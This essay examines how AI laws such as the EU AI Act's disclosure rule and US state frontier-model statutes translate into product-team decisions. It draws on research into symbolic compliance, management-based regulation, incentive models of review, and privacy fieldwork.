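# How safety requirements reach the teams that ship AI products

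## The rules, the departments and the release decision

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on companies, and many AI developers have added their own safety policies. But engineers, product managers and testers determine most of what a product does through hundreds of small choices before launch, usually under deadline. A safety rule helps customers only if it influences those choices. Otherwise it results only in policies and reports from the legal and compliance departments.

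Social scientists and economists have studied this gap for decades, but seldom inside AI companies, so much of the useful evidence comes from other industries. Three terms apply across all these industries, including AI. Frontline staff are the people who do the work a rule covers, such as software engineers, loan officers and poultry plant workers. Release is when a product, model, loan or batch leaves the team's control and reaches customers. A release review is a required check that can delay, change or stop a release.

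### One requirement, from statute to launch

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they are informed they are dealing with AI. The provider is, roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on how to comply. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant". The system must also say that it is AI whenever a user asks.

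Suppose a retailer wants a customer-service chatbot for its website and phone line. A lawyer first has to decide whether the rule covers the retailer. If the retailer retrained another company's system and launched it under its own brand, the guidelines treat the retailer as the provider of a new system, so it cannot leave the notice to the supplier. The lawyer also has to decide whether the exception for obvious AI applies. The Commission would limit that exception to cases where there is almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant open only to professional developers, so a public helpdesk chatbot does not qualify. If the lawyer wrongly decides that the rule doesn't cover the retailer or that the exception applies, the engineers won't hear about the requirement.

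Suppose the lawyer gets both right and writes a company policy: "Tell customers when they are dealing with AI." The policy is accurate, but it already leaves out the timing, the phone line and the case of a customer who asks.

A product manager turns the policy into one task, which is to add an AI badge to the chat window. The law also requires a spoken notice on the phone line and a chatbot that reliably says it is an AI when someone types "am I talking to a real person?" The badge does not control that answer, which depends on the underlying model's training and instructions. Another team or the supplier may be responsible for those.

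The tester then checks what the task describes, finds the badge and records a pass. In a more thorough test, the tester would ask the customer's question in many wordings and languages, early and late in long conversations, and count the failures. The guidelines call for disclosure in every such situation, but a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the chatbot claims to be human in three of 200 attempts, somebody has to decide whether to release the product.

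The retailer makes that decision in its release review, if it has one. The test result matters only if it reaches someone who has the authority to postpone the launch and a reason to do so. Otherwise, it goes on a list of known issues.

The disclosure requirement can also be overlooked before and after the launch. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but the Commission's guidelines note that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a team tries the chatbot on real customers in March but schedules its legal review for the full launch in May, the review is two months late. After launch, the duty lasts as long as the system does, but a marketing employee who rewrites the chatbot's instructions to make it sound warmer can undo the disclosure without triggering any review.

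The law's requirements all apply to the company. For companies that use AI systems, the guidelines state that employees acting under the company's instructions do not count as separate "deployers", the Act's word for those who use AI systems. Any pressure the engineer feels therefore has to come from inside the company.

### What AI laws now demand inside companies

The AI Act applies in stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules, including transparency duties, on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment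 and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management systems, appeared only in October 2026.

The delay matters here because the high-risk chapter regulates a company's engineering more closely than any other part of the Act. It covers the quality of training and test data, technical documentation and a quality management system for the whole provider. The same amending law weakened the Act's main provision on staff knowledge, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

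One change instead tightened the Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company can break the ban without intending to produce such material if it releases a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and output filters, which are all engineering tasks.

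Three American states have instead passed laws on frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, which California and Illinois define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

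California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the others. According to the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Such safety frameworks state which risks a developer tests for and what must be true before it releases a model. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release, and which internal governance practices ensure that it does so. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The statute does not fix a level of risk at which a release has to stop, and leaves the developer to decide whether to set one.

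New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that date, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An amendment brought the law close to California's and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

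Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state. The main duties begin on 1 January 2028, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to have a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them real power. Of all the provisions in the three state laws, this one comes closest to addressing who can stop a release. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the audit requirement may mark the next phase of AI regulation, in which outside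 verification is added to disclosure.

Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. An employee who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The channel is for "covered employees", whom the Act defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition covers a safety team but probably excludes most product managers.

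Some of these duties require more of frontline staff than others. A company can register, file a statement or publish a report through its legal department, with some facts from the engineers. Article 50(1) and the ban on sexual images require the product itself to behave differently. The state frameworks fall in between, because they change a product only if the company has written a condition strict enough to matter and someone applies it before release. California and Illinois forbid large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, which gives the lawyers who approve those statements a reason to find out what the engineers did. Still, the California act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a modest stated purpose, which is "to create more transparency".

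### The departments and the three lines model

Four groups inside a company handle a requirement like the chatbot notice. The legal department interprets the law and defends the company in disputes. The compliance function is responsible for making sure the company follows its rules, and some companies place it within the legal department. The product team, which includes product managers, designers, engineers and testers, builds the product and is responsible for its features and launch date. Internal audit examines samples of the company's work, usually after the work is done, and reports to the board of directors or its audit committee.

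The three lines model is the usual way to divide duties among them. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes it, and banks adopted it early. Operational staff form the first line and are responsible for the risks their work creates. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which sets standards, advises, and challenges the first line's work. Internal audit is the third line and checks both. In the retailer's case, the product team would be responsible for whether the chatbot is honest about itself, compliance staff would ask for the evidence, and an auditor might later review ten launches to check whether anyone had asked for it.

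The model only assigns responsibility and does not give the second line any power to block a launch. It can also backfire if the product team starts to see safety as the compliance function's job. Lawyers fit into it awkwardly because they advise the same managers whose plans they may need to oppose.

Companies fill in the scheme in different ways. Five arrangements matter for the evidence, and many companies combine them:

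- Central legal sign-off: a lawyer at headquarters must approve the release, usually on the strength of documents that the product team supplies. The lawyer knows the law and may never open the product.
- Embedded specialists: a person with legal, privacy or safety expertise works within the product team and can raise the phone line while the design is still cheap to change. The risk is that the specialist comes to share the team's deadline.
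- Independent reviewers: a reviewer checks the frontline work itself, reports to someone outside the team and earns nothing extra for volume or speed.
- Self-certification: the team or company that did the work declares that it meets the rules. The EU will lean on this heavily. Among the listed high-risk uses, the European Union's catalogue of systems for outside assessment bodies contains only biometric and emotion-recognition systems, so makers of recruitment or credit-scoring tools will assess their own products.
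- Outside verification: someone from another organisation does the checking, as in the Illinois audits. An annual audit examines the company's controls and may come months after a given release. Some AI developers also let outside evaluators test a model before it goes out.

### Why "caught before release" is hard to count

Counting the violations that each arrangement catches is an unreliable way to compare them, because the count depends on both how many violations a team's work contains and what share of them its checks detect. If the work contains *V* violations before release and the checks detect a share *d* of them, the company records *V* × *d* catches and releases the other *V* × (1 − *d*).

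Suppose one team produces 100 violations and detects 20% of them, so it records 20 and releases 80. A second team produces 40 and detects 80%, so it records 32 and releases 8. The second team records 60% more violations, even though its customers encounter a tenth as many. A manager who rewards low counts will reward the first team and teach both teams to look less hard.

Counting the violations found after release helps only a little, because somebody has to notice them, and a customer who believed the chatbot was a person would not know to complain. Prevention also makes the counts harder to interpret. If the retailer builds the AI notice into a shared component that every chat window uses, the number of violations and the number the review catches both fall towards zero, so the review appears to do little. Even when a review does find a fault, the company can record it and launch anyway.

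Researchers have found partial solutions. In an experiment, they can plant the errors themselves, so they know *V*. In company records, they can look for an outcome that occurs regardless of who did the checking, or for a time when the reviewers changed but the work did not. Interviews can't measure *V* or *d*, but unlike counts, they can show where a requirement was lost on its way to the team.

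### Why banks, food plants and privacy offices are useful comparisons

Finance has the best data on approval decisions because banks make many similar loans and record who approved each one. Whether the borrower later repays or defaults also doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. An AI developer releases only a few models a year, to millions of people at once, and often nobody can trace a later harm to a particular decision.

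In food plants, speed conflicts with safety checks because stopping the production line costs money. Governments have also shifted inspection tasks from government inspectors to company employees and required plants to monitor critical control points, the production steps where a hazard can be controlled. Both changes resemble what AI laws require of developers. But food plants mostly face known hazards, such as salmonella, which a laboratory can test for. There is no comparable test for many of the harms that worry AI regulators.

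Privacy is the closest comparison, because engineers, often at the same companies, have spent many years turning broad legal language into software. But privacy rules largely concern which data a company collects, keeps and shares, and an engineer can usually trace data through code and databases. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no line of code to inspect for a rule such as the one that a chatbot must not claim to be human. The team can find out whether the model follows the rule only by testing it.

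## Theories of why rules stop at the legal department or reach the work

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an influential explanation of why a law can prompt much activity inside companies without changing daily conduct much. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define the term. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, according to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*.

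### How visible structures come to count as compliance

Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, Dobbin writes that personnel managers and diversity consultants encouraged employers to do this by exaggerating the legal risk. When employees sued, the companies' lawyers cited these measures as evidence of good faith. Judges at first mentioned them only occasionally but later treated them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted grievance procedures as a defence in some harassment cases.

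Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the companies that a law regulates end up defining what counts as complying with it. Symbolic compliance often spreads as a result, in the form of policies, staff positions and paperwork that signal obedience to a rule without changing the work it covers. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Gilad, in *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, argues that regulators and companies repeatedly take turns reframing a rule, even when the company is committed to complying.

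The best evidence concerns the courts. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that judges increasingly deferred to these structures as they became common. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) then studied who won in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In one case they describe, the harassment policy told an employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court still ruled for the employer and wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

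By 1999, judges were deferring to employers' structures in more than 35% of district court opinions, compared with 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, almost as much as the roughly 70% cut from a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

Some judges may have chosen the winner first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and her co-authors doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in rulings where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. Court opinions also can't show whether a policy worked inside the company, so Krieger and colleagues rely on earlier workplace research for that. This research found compliance offices with no real authority and diversity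 training that did little for women and minorities. But it also found that hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers when the company had to answer to the government for meeting them.

Edelman's account allows for structures that work. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on financial regulation, takes three conditions that favour symbolic compliance from her book: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. Dobbin's example from finance is the ethics codes that companies adopted after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Consultants drafted them from one-size-fits-all guidelines "with no teeth". *The Organizational Dynamics of Compliance With the UK Modern Slavery Act* (Monciardini, Bernaz and Andhov, 2021) uses the theory to explain disappointing compliance among food and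 tobacco companies.

The new AI laws meet these conditions to different degrees. California's SB 53 lets the developer decide when, if ever, to stop, and the catastrophes it addresses are too rare to track by counting, so symbolic compliance is a serious danger. The chatbot notice in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is easier to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is human.

### Making companies write and follow their own plans

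Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, are more hopeful about rules that leave companies to fill in the details. They classify regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. To keep a chatbot from misleading people, for example, a regulator could control what the company does by prescribing a banner with fixed wording, or control the result by setting a maximum rate of false claims to be human. It could also intervene at the planning stage, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, by requiring the company to work out where its chatbot might mislead people, write controls, test them and keep records.

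They recommend it when companies differ too much for a single prescribed method and the regulator can't cheaply measure results. Food safety is their leading example. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a plant lists its hazards, finds the production steps where it can control them, sets a limit for each step, monitors the step and plans what to do if the limit is broken. People at the plant know its equipment and staff far better than an inspector could. Managers and employees are also more likely to accept rules that their own organisation wrote.

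Whether a company carries out its plan depends partly on whether doing so is profitable. A Massachusetts law required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but did not require them to follow the plans. About 80% of surveyed facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects, which fits the law's premise that planning would reveal changes that made economic sense. But safety measures often cost a company money without earning or saving it any. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a company that would neither plan properly nor follow its plan without enforcement. In the food industry, one reason is that investigators can seldom trace contamination to a particular processing plant.

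Badly designed enforcement can discourage a company from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company believes a study of its processes has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving. The study is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so it will pay for any study that costs less. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a safety improvement on which the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million, the study is worth minus $100,000, and the company would decline it even if it were free. A product team is in a similar position if testing is optional but every fault it finds delays the launch.

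Early inspections of HACCP food-safety plans show how hard such plans are to enforce. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of the visits the production line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. Meat and poultry plants always had government inspectors on site, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that the hazards only a company's own experts would recognise are often the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan.

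Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules to cover most of their risks. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postal codes, and it could prevent developers from testing for the problem. They would instead require companies to identify possible failures, write procedures for their engineers to follow, and keep monitoring after release. Outside auditors could examine the plans. Coglianese and Crum suggest that such an auditor might have asked for more night-time testing before a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona road in 2018.

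Coglianese and Crum see this approach in Article 9 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply but requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems. They cite evidence from other fields that the approach works. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required prevention plans, and foodborne illness fell after HACCP. Ollinger (2004), in *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality*, also reports that flexible rules such as HACCP affected meat and poultry safety more than rigid ones. But he compared different plants, and a well-run plant may both follow its plan and produce cleaner meat for other reasons. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make this approach the main form of environmental protection.

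The main difficulty is that management-based regulation suits almost the same conditions in which Edelman would expect symbolic compliance. In both cases the law leaves the details open and outsiders can't easily see the results. Whether a plan is useful or symbolic depends on whether a competent person with some power checks the work as well as the document. Coglianese and Crum accept this, and they want audits because companies may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight. But an auditor can make the judges' mistake too. An auditor in Illinois would be checking only the visible part if they confirmed that a senior person is in charge of the safety framework but didn't ask whether that person has delayed a release.

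### Lawyers or product teams

The best case for having a company's central legal department, rather than its product teams, apply a rule rests on expertise, consistency and independence. A product manager is unlikely to know when retraining a chatbot makes the company its legal provider. If ten product teams each decide what counts as an "obvious" AI system, the company may tell a regulator one thing about its helpdesk and another about its phone line. A lawyer at headquarters doesn't miss a bonus when one team launches late, so she can refuse a weak argument that the team badly wants to believe.

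The best argument for operational ownership, in which the product team is responsible for compliance, is that the team knows things that never reach the lawyer's documents. Its engineers know that the chatbot behaves differently in long conversations, or that marketing staff can edit its instructions. Coglianese and Lazer make the same point about front-line employees in general, who often know the best way to reach a goal set by their superiors. The team is also involved early, so it can include the phone line's spoken notice in the first design with almost no extra work, whereas a lawyer who discovers the omission a week before launch has to ask for a delay.

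Lawyers are better placed to catch a misreading of the law, and product teams to catch a fault in the product, so a sensible company would involve both. But operational ownership has a weakness that more knowledge does not fix, because the people who know the most about the product are usually also the people whose pay and reputation depend on releasing it.

### One person with two conflicting tasks

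*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) traces a general argument about competing tasks to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a manager wants an employee to ship products on time and to check them for violations. The manager can easily see whether she met the deadline but can hardly measure the violations she prevented. The more the manager rewards punctuality, the more effort she moves from checking to shipping. Paying her for the violations she finds isn't a simple remedy, because a high count may only mean that the earlier work was careless. The company can weaken the reward for speed, which has its own drawback, or give the checking to somebody else.

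Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that an organisation can make better decisions by giving two people opposite goals, so that one looks for reasons to release the product and the other for reasons to stop it. Berg compares this to a trial with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and to the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against making someone a saint. A single investigator who finds good evidence on both sides may have little to show for the effort, while each advocate has a reason to keep looking for evidence. Banks often work this way, and Berg tested the idea on mortgages at a bank that paid loan officers by loan volume and reviewers a fixed salary.

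Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld raised an objection based on experiments they published in 2006, which suggest that people may do less when they see monitoring as a means of control. Berg calls this the hidden cost of control. An engineer who used to test carefully out of professional pride may do only what the checklist requires once compliance staff start inspecting her work. The monitoring is then worthwhile only if the reviewers find more problems than she stops finding.

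### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how these incentives interact. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any study. An employee is about to release a product and can check it first. The model uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the product contains a violation.
- *d* is the chance that a check finds it.
- *q* is the chance that someone traces a released violation to her.
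- *L* is the penalty she then suffers.
- *b* is what she loses by delaying the release to fix a violation.
- *c* is what the check costs her in time and effort.

If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p·q·L*. If she does, she pays *c*, loses *b* whenever she finds a violation, and still risks the penalty for a violation that she misses. Her expected loss is then *c* + *p·d·b* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*q·L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that she gains by checking only if

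*p·d*·(*qL* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6 and *L* = 50, and that the employee loses 10 from a delay. An independent reviewer loses nothing.

| Who checks | *q* | *b* | *qL* − *b* | Checks if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, violations seldom traced | 0.1 | 10 | −5 | never checks |
| Employee, violations often traced | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Reviewer, violations seldom traced | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 |
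| Reviewer, violations often traced | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 1.5 |

When *q* is 0.1, the employee expects to lose 5 if she releases a violation and 10 if she stops to fix it, so she never checks, however easy checking is. A more accurate test makes checking less attractive to her because it finds more of the faults she would rather not know about. Even if a colleague pointed out a violation, she would do better to release the product. A higher penalty changes her mind only once *L* exceeds 100.

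If *q* rises to 0.5, her expected penalty rises to 25, and she checks whenever checking costs her less than 0.9. A company might raise *q* that far by recording who approved each release and tracing complaints back to that decision.

The reviewer checks even when *q* is only 0.1, provided the check costs less than 0.3. This assumes the reviewer faces the same penalty as the employee. A reviewer who loses nothing from a delay or a harmful release has no reason to check. A reviewer who loses only from a harmful release has little reason to approve a borderline product, so the company also needs a way to discourage needless refusals.

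The model leaves out conscience, which matters a great deal in practice. If harming a customer would bother the employee more than losing 5 would, a check that takes little effort becomes worthwhile for her even when *q* is 0.1.

### Adding a second check

Now suppose the reviewer checks the product after the employee. If the employee finds a share *d*₁ of the violations and the reviewer finds a share *d*₂ of those that remain, together they catch *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)·*d*₂. If each finds 60%, they catch 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so 16 of every 100 violations reach customers instead of 40. The 84% figure requires the two checks to be independent. If the reviewer only reads the employee's test report, both will tend to miss the same violations and the total will stay close to 60%.

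The gain also shrinks if the employee relaxes. If she now finds only 30%, the two together catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the company gets half the improvement it expected. A weak second check can even do harm. If the second checker is a lawyer who sees only documents and finds 40% of what she misses, the two catch 76% when she stays careful but 58% when she relaxes, slightly less than the 60% she caught alone when she was careful.

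The employee may check less even if she resents no one. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the reviewer will find 60% of whatever violations she leaves in the product. Those violations will delay her equally whoever finds them, so her own check matters only for the other 40%. The most she will spend on checking falls from 0.9 to 0.36. It falls further if everyone blames the reviewer for whatever gets through, as happened at the bank in Berg, where people attributed excessive loan defaults to a failure of risk management.

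A company can counter this by making the employee worse off when the reviewer finds a problem. If each discovery carries an extra penalty of 10 for her, perhaps because her manager hears about it, the most she will spend on checking rises from 0.36 to 0.72. Even when *q* is only 0.1, she will now spend up to 0.24, whereas without the reviewer she would not have checked at all. However, the penalty also gives her a reason to hide problems from the reviewer.

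### What the evidence can test

These arguments lead to predictions that records, experiments and interviews can test:

- If Edelman is right, the number of policies, officers and training courses in a company will be a poor guide to its violations wherever the law is vague and the results are hard to see. Targets that outsiders can check should work better.
- Management-based regulation should reduce harm where inspectors can judge a company's plan and watch the work, and do much less where they only read its records.
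- Where delay is costly to the person who checks, tracing releases to named people should increase checking more than training or better tools do.
- Reviewers who gain nothing from volume should stop bad releases that the team would have approved. Their advantage should shrink if they depend on the team for all their information. The food inspection pilots, in which plant employees took over tasks from government inspectors, test the opposite change.
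- Employees should check less after a company adds a reviewer. If they are simply relying on the reviewer, the drop should be largest where reviews are thorough and being caught costs them little. If they resent the control, as Falk and Kosfeld's experiments suggest, they should check less even when the reviewer rarely finds anything.
- Specialists who join a team during design should change the product itself, while lawyers who see it just before launch should mostly change its wording and documents.

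## Interviews and field observation in privacy: lawyers, privacy officers and engineers

Privacy researchers disagree about whether specialists inside a company change what it builds. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported on interviews with the heads of privacy at leading American companies, who described trained staff throughout the business units raising problems while a product was still being designed. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, few of whom remembered ever meeting with a privacy specialist or a lawyer.

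### What privacy officers described

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven American companies and found that they paid little attention to privacy. Some had no policy on important questions, and others ignored the policies they had. Executives left the subject to middle managers, one of whom admitted that they usually didn't know the right answer and just tried something. Smith blamed vague laws and wanted clearer ones, with a government board to enforce them.

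Bamberger and Mulligan took up the question again in 2008 and eventually covered five countries: the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. By 2012 they had held more than sixty interviews, most in person and at least an hour and a half long (*Privacy in Europe*, 2013). They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the leaders in the field, so most of the privacy officers they met worked for large companies. They also read organisation charts and training materials, and talked to some of the managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies. They wanted to learn what the best companies did, and they did not claim that other companies matched them.

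The American officers treated the law as a minimum and said their main aim was to meet customers' expectations. They thought a company needed both a senior privacy officer with access to the board and trained staff in every business unit. One company had 20 staff who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own units. In some companies, each unit had a privacy lead who helped design new products and reported to the chief privacy officer. In others, junior staff spotted problems and passed them to an expert, or managers filled in a questionnaire to get a project through a privacy "checkpoint". The executives who ran the business units were accountable for the results. One chief privacy officer said the privacy team's job was to help the units comply, and that a unit with bad news to report could expect an audit.

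The United States still had no general privacy statute, so the change since 1994 must have had other causes. Bamberger and Mulligan give much of the credit to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which had begun to punish careless handling of data as an "unfair or deceptive" practice. They also credit laws in 45 states that made companies tell people about data breaches, pressure from campaigners and the press, and a new professional association for privacy staff.

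They argue that the law's vagueness even helped, because executives couldn't look up what to do and so deferred to the privacy officer. One officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant.

This fits poorly with Edelman's theory, which predicts symbolic compliance where the law is vague. The law was just as vague when Smith found neglect, but the FTC and the breach laws had since made failures public and expensive. Vagueness may therefore help a privacy officer only when the company fears consequences from outside.

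### One European directive, three kinds of company

Germany, France and Spain all applied the same 1995 European directive on data protection, but Bamberger and Mulligan found that their companies responded differently. German companies organised privacy much as the leading American companies did, while French and Spanish companies concentrated on registering their data and filing reports. They suggest that companies have less reason to develop their own expertise where a regulator keeps it to itself and demands detailed formalities.

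Few of the French officers had more than one or two colleagues working full-time on privacy. More than half also had other duties, and some gave privacy only 15 or 20% of their time. None described dedicated experts inside the business units. One remembered starting out "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss.

Some of the French officers preferred to keep the expertise in one place, but one of them described a drawback. The officer heard about every big, expensive project because the whole company knew of it, but was sure that some smaller projects, which could also do serious harm if handled badly, went ahead without the officer's knowledge. This is better evidence for embedded specialists than the American officers' praise of their own networks, because it comes from someone admitting a weakness in the central office they run.

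French companies were also starting to change. The French regulator, the CNIL, had cut back on paperwork and was carrying out more surprise inspections, which rose by half in 2012. A 2011 law let it publicise them. Privacy officers described its 2010 ruling against a tutoring company, Acadomia, as a turning point. At one company, the chief executive heard about the risk to its reputation and paid for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the fields where staff typed comments. This is one of the few cases in the interviews where a reader can follow enforcement through to a change in software. In the earlier model's terms, the CNIL had raised *q*, the chance that someone traces a violation to its source, and a manager responded by paying for checks.

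The three countries differ in many ways besides their regulators, including the press, the role of labour and how companies are run. Interviews with a handful of privacy officers in each country can't show which difference mattered, so the idea that open-ended law produces better practice remains an interpretation.

### What engineers and outside lawyers described

Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers in the United States, and 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on interviews with about 40 of these people. Waldman found perhaps a third of the interviewees through other interviewees and met others at technology conferences. All but one wanted some degree of anonymity. Like Bamberger and Mulligan, Waldman does not claim the sample is representative.

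Many of the engineers took privacy to mean either telling users what happened to their data or keeping hackers out. One said that many colleagues believed data was private once they had encrypted it. But encryption doesn't stop a company from collecting too much data or finding a new use for it. An engineer who equates privacy with security can do careful security work and believe the privacy requirement is met without ever examining how the company itself collects and uses data.

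Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company, one of them in a five-minute talk. Some had never met a privacy specialist, and a former Facebook employee said it was easy to go a year without talking to anyone who wasn't an engineer or programmer. At one start-up, a privacy problem went into the engineers' queue behind work on speed and new features. Some larger companies had checklists and assessment tools that their engineers had never heard of.

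Google set up a privacy team in 2010 that was supposed to work alongside product designers. Former employees described something closer to central sign-off, in which the team cleared a product late in the design process and mostly wanted to know whether anyone could hack it. One recalled a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three had the impression that the privacy team didn't want to get in the designers' way.

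The outside lawyers were even further removed from the product. To update a privacy notice, most researched the law and then asked the client's lawyers or chief technology officer how the company used data. Few spoke to the engineers. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC to read, because nobody else read them.

These lawyers could recognise a subtle problem, such as a shop's plan to link its loyalty scheme to facial tracking, but they waited for the client to ask. Several lawyers employed by technology companies also waited to be asked, and said they were always available. The engineers had little or no training in privacy and often didn't know that they had a question to ask. A problem could therefore reach the product without anyone raising it, even when both sides did their jobs as they understood them.

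### How much depends on whom they asked

Waldman saw the engineers' accounts as adding to the earlier research. In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, an article from the professional association IAPP, he said that Bamberger and Mulligan had "pioneered this research agenda" and that he was asking whether engineers had accepted what privacy officers wanted.

Some of the conflict comes from people's different positions in the company. In a company of 50,000, the American network of 20 full-time and 300 part-time staff would amount to one person for every 156 employees. The chief privacy officer could truthfully describe a large network even if an engineer had never met anyone in it. The engineer might also have followed a privacy decision without knowing it, because a product manager had dropped a risky feature before the work reached her. The officer might believe that engineers were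 using a checklist that none of them had opened.

The choice of companies matters too. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders, while Waldman included start-ups with no privacy staff. But complaints from Google, which had a dedicated privacy team, were like those from smaller companies.

Waldman's later fieldwork suggests that job titles are only part of the explanation. For the book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman spent nearly four years interviewing executives, in-house lawyers, privacy professionals and engineers, reading internal procedures and watching design work. Many of the privacy professionals sincerely wanted to protect customers, but Waldman argues that their employers limited what they could do by moving budgets elsewhere, isolating their departments and placing them in reporting lines that stifled them. Employees who spent their days on notices and checklists gradually came to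 mistake the paperwork for compliance.

The two sides also use different standards. Bamberger and Mulligan were interested in how companies organised and paid for privacy work. Waldman wants products that collect less data, and counts Google and Facebook as failures because their business depends on collecting it. A company could obey every privacy law and still fail Waldman's test. Whether engineers hear about a legal requirement is a narrower question, and their memories of training and meetings are better evidence for it than a general complaint about surveillance.

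Both sides agree that regulators affect how companies handle privacy. Waldman found that companies did more to build privacy into design after a regulator took strong action against them, and some of the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had their jobs because of FTC cases.

Later authors sometimes draw conclusions that these interviews can't support. In *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*, Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) write that Bamberger and Mulligan found better privacy outcomes where companies embedded specialists in their business units. The privacy officers believed this for good reasons, such as hearing about projects early enough to change them. But showing better outcomes would require comparing violations in products from companies with and without such specialists. Officers and engineers can't make that comparison from memory, though they can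 say how a requirement arrived, why people did or didn't act on it, and what got in the way.

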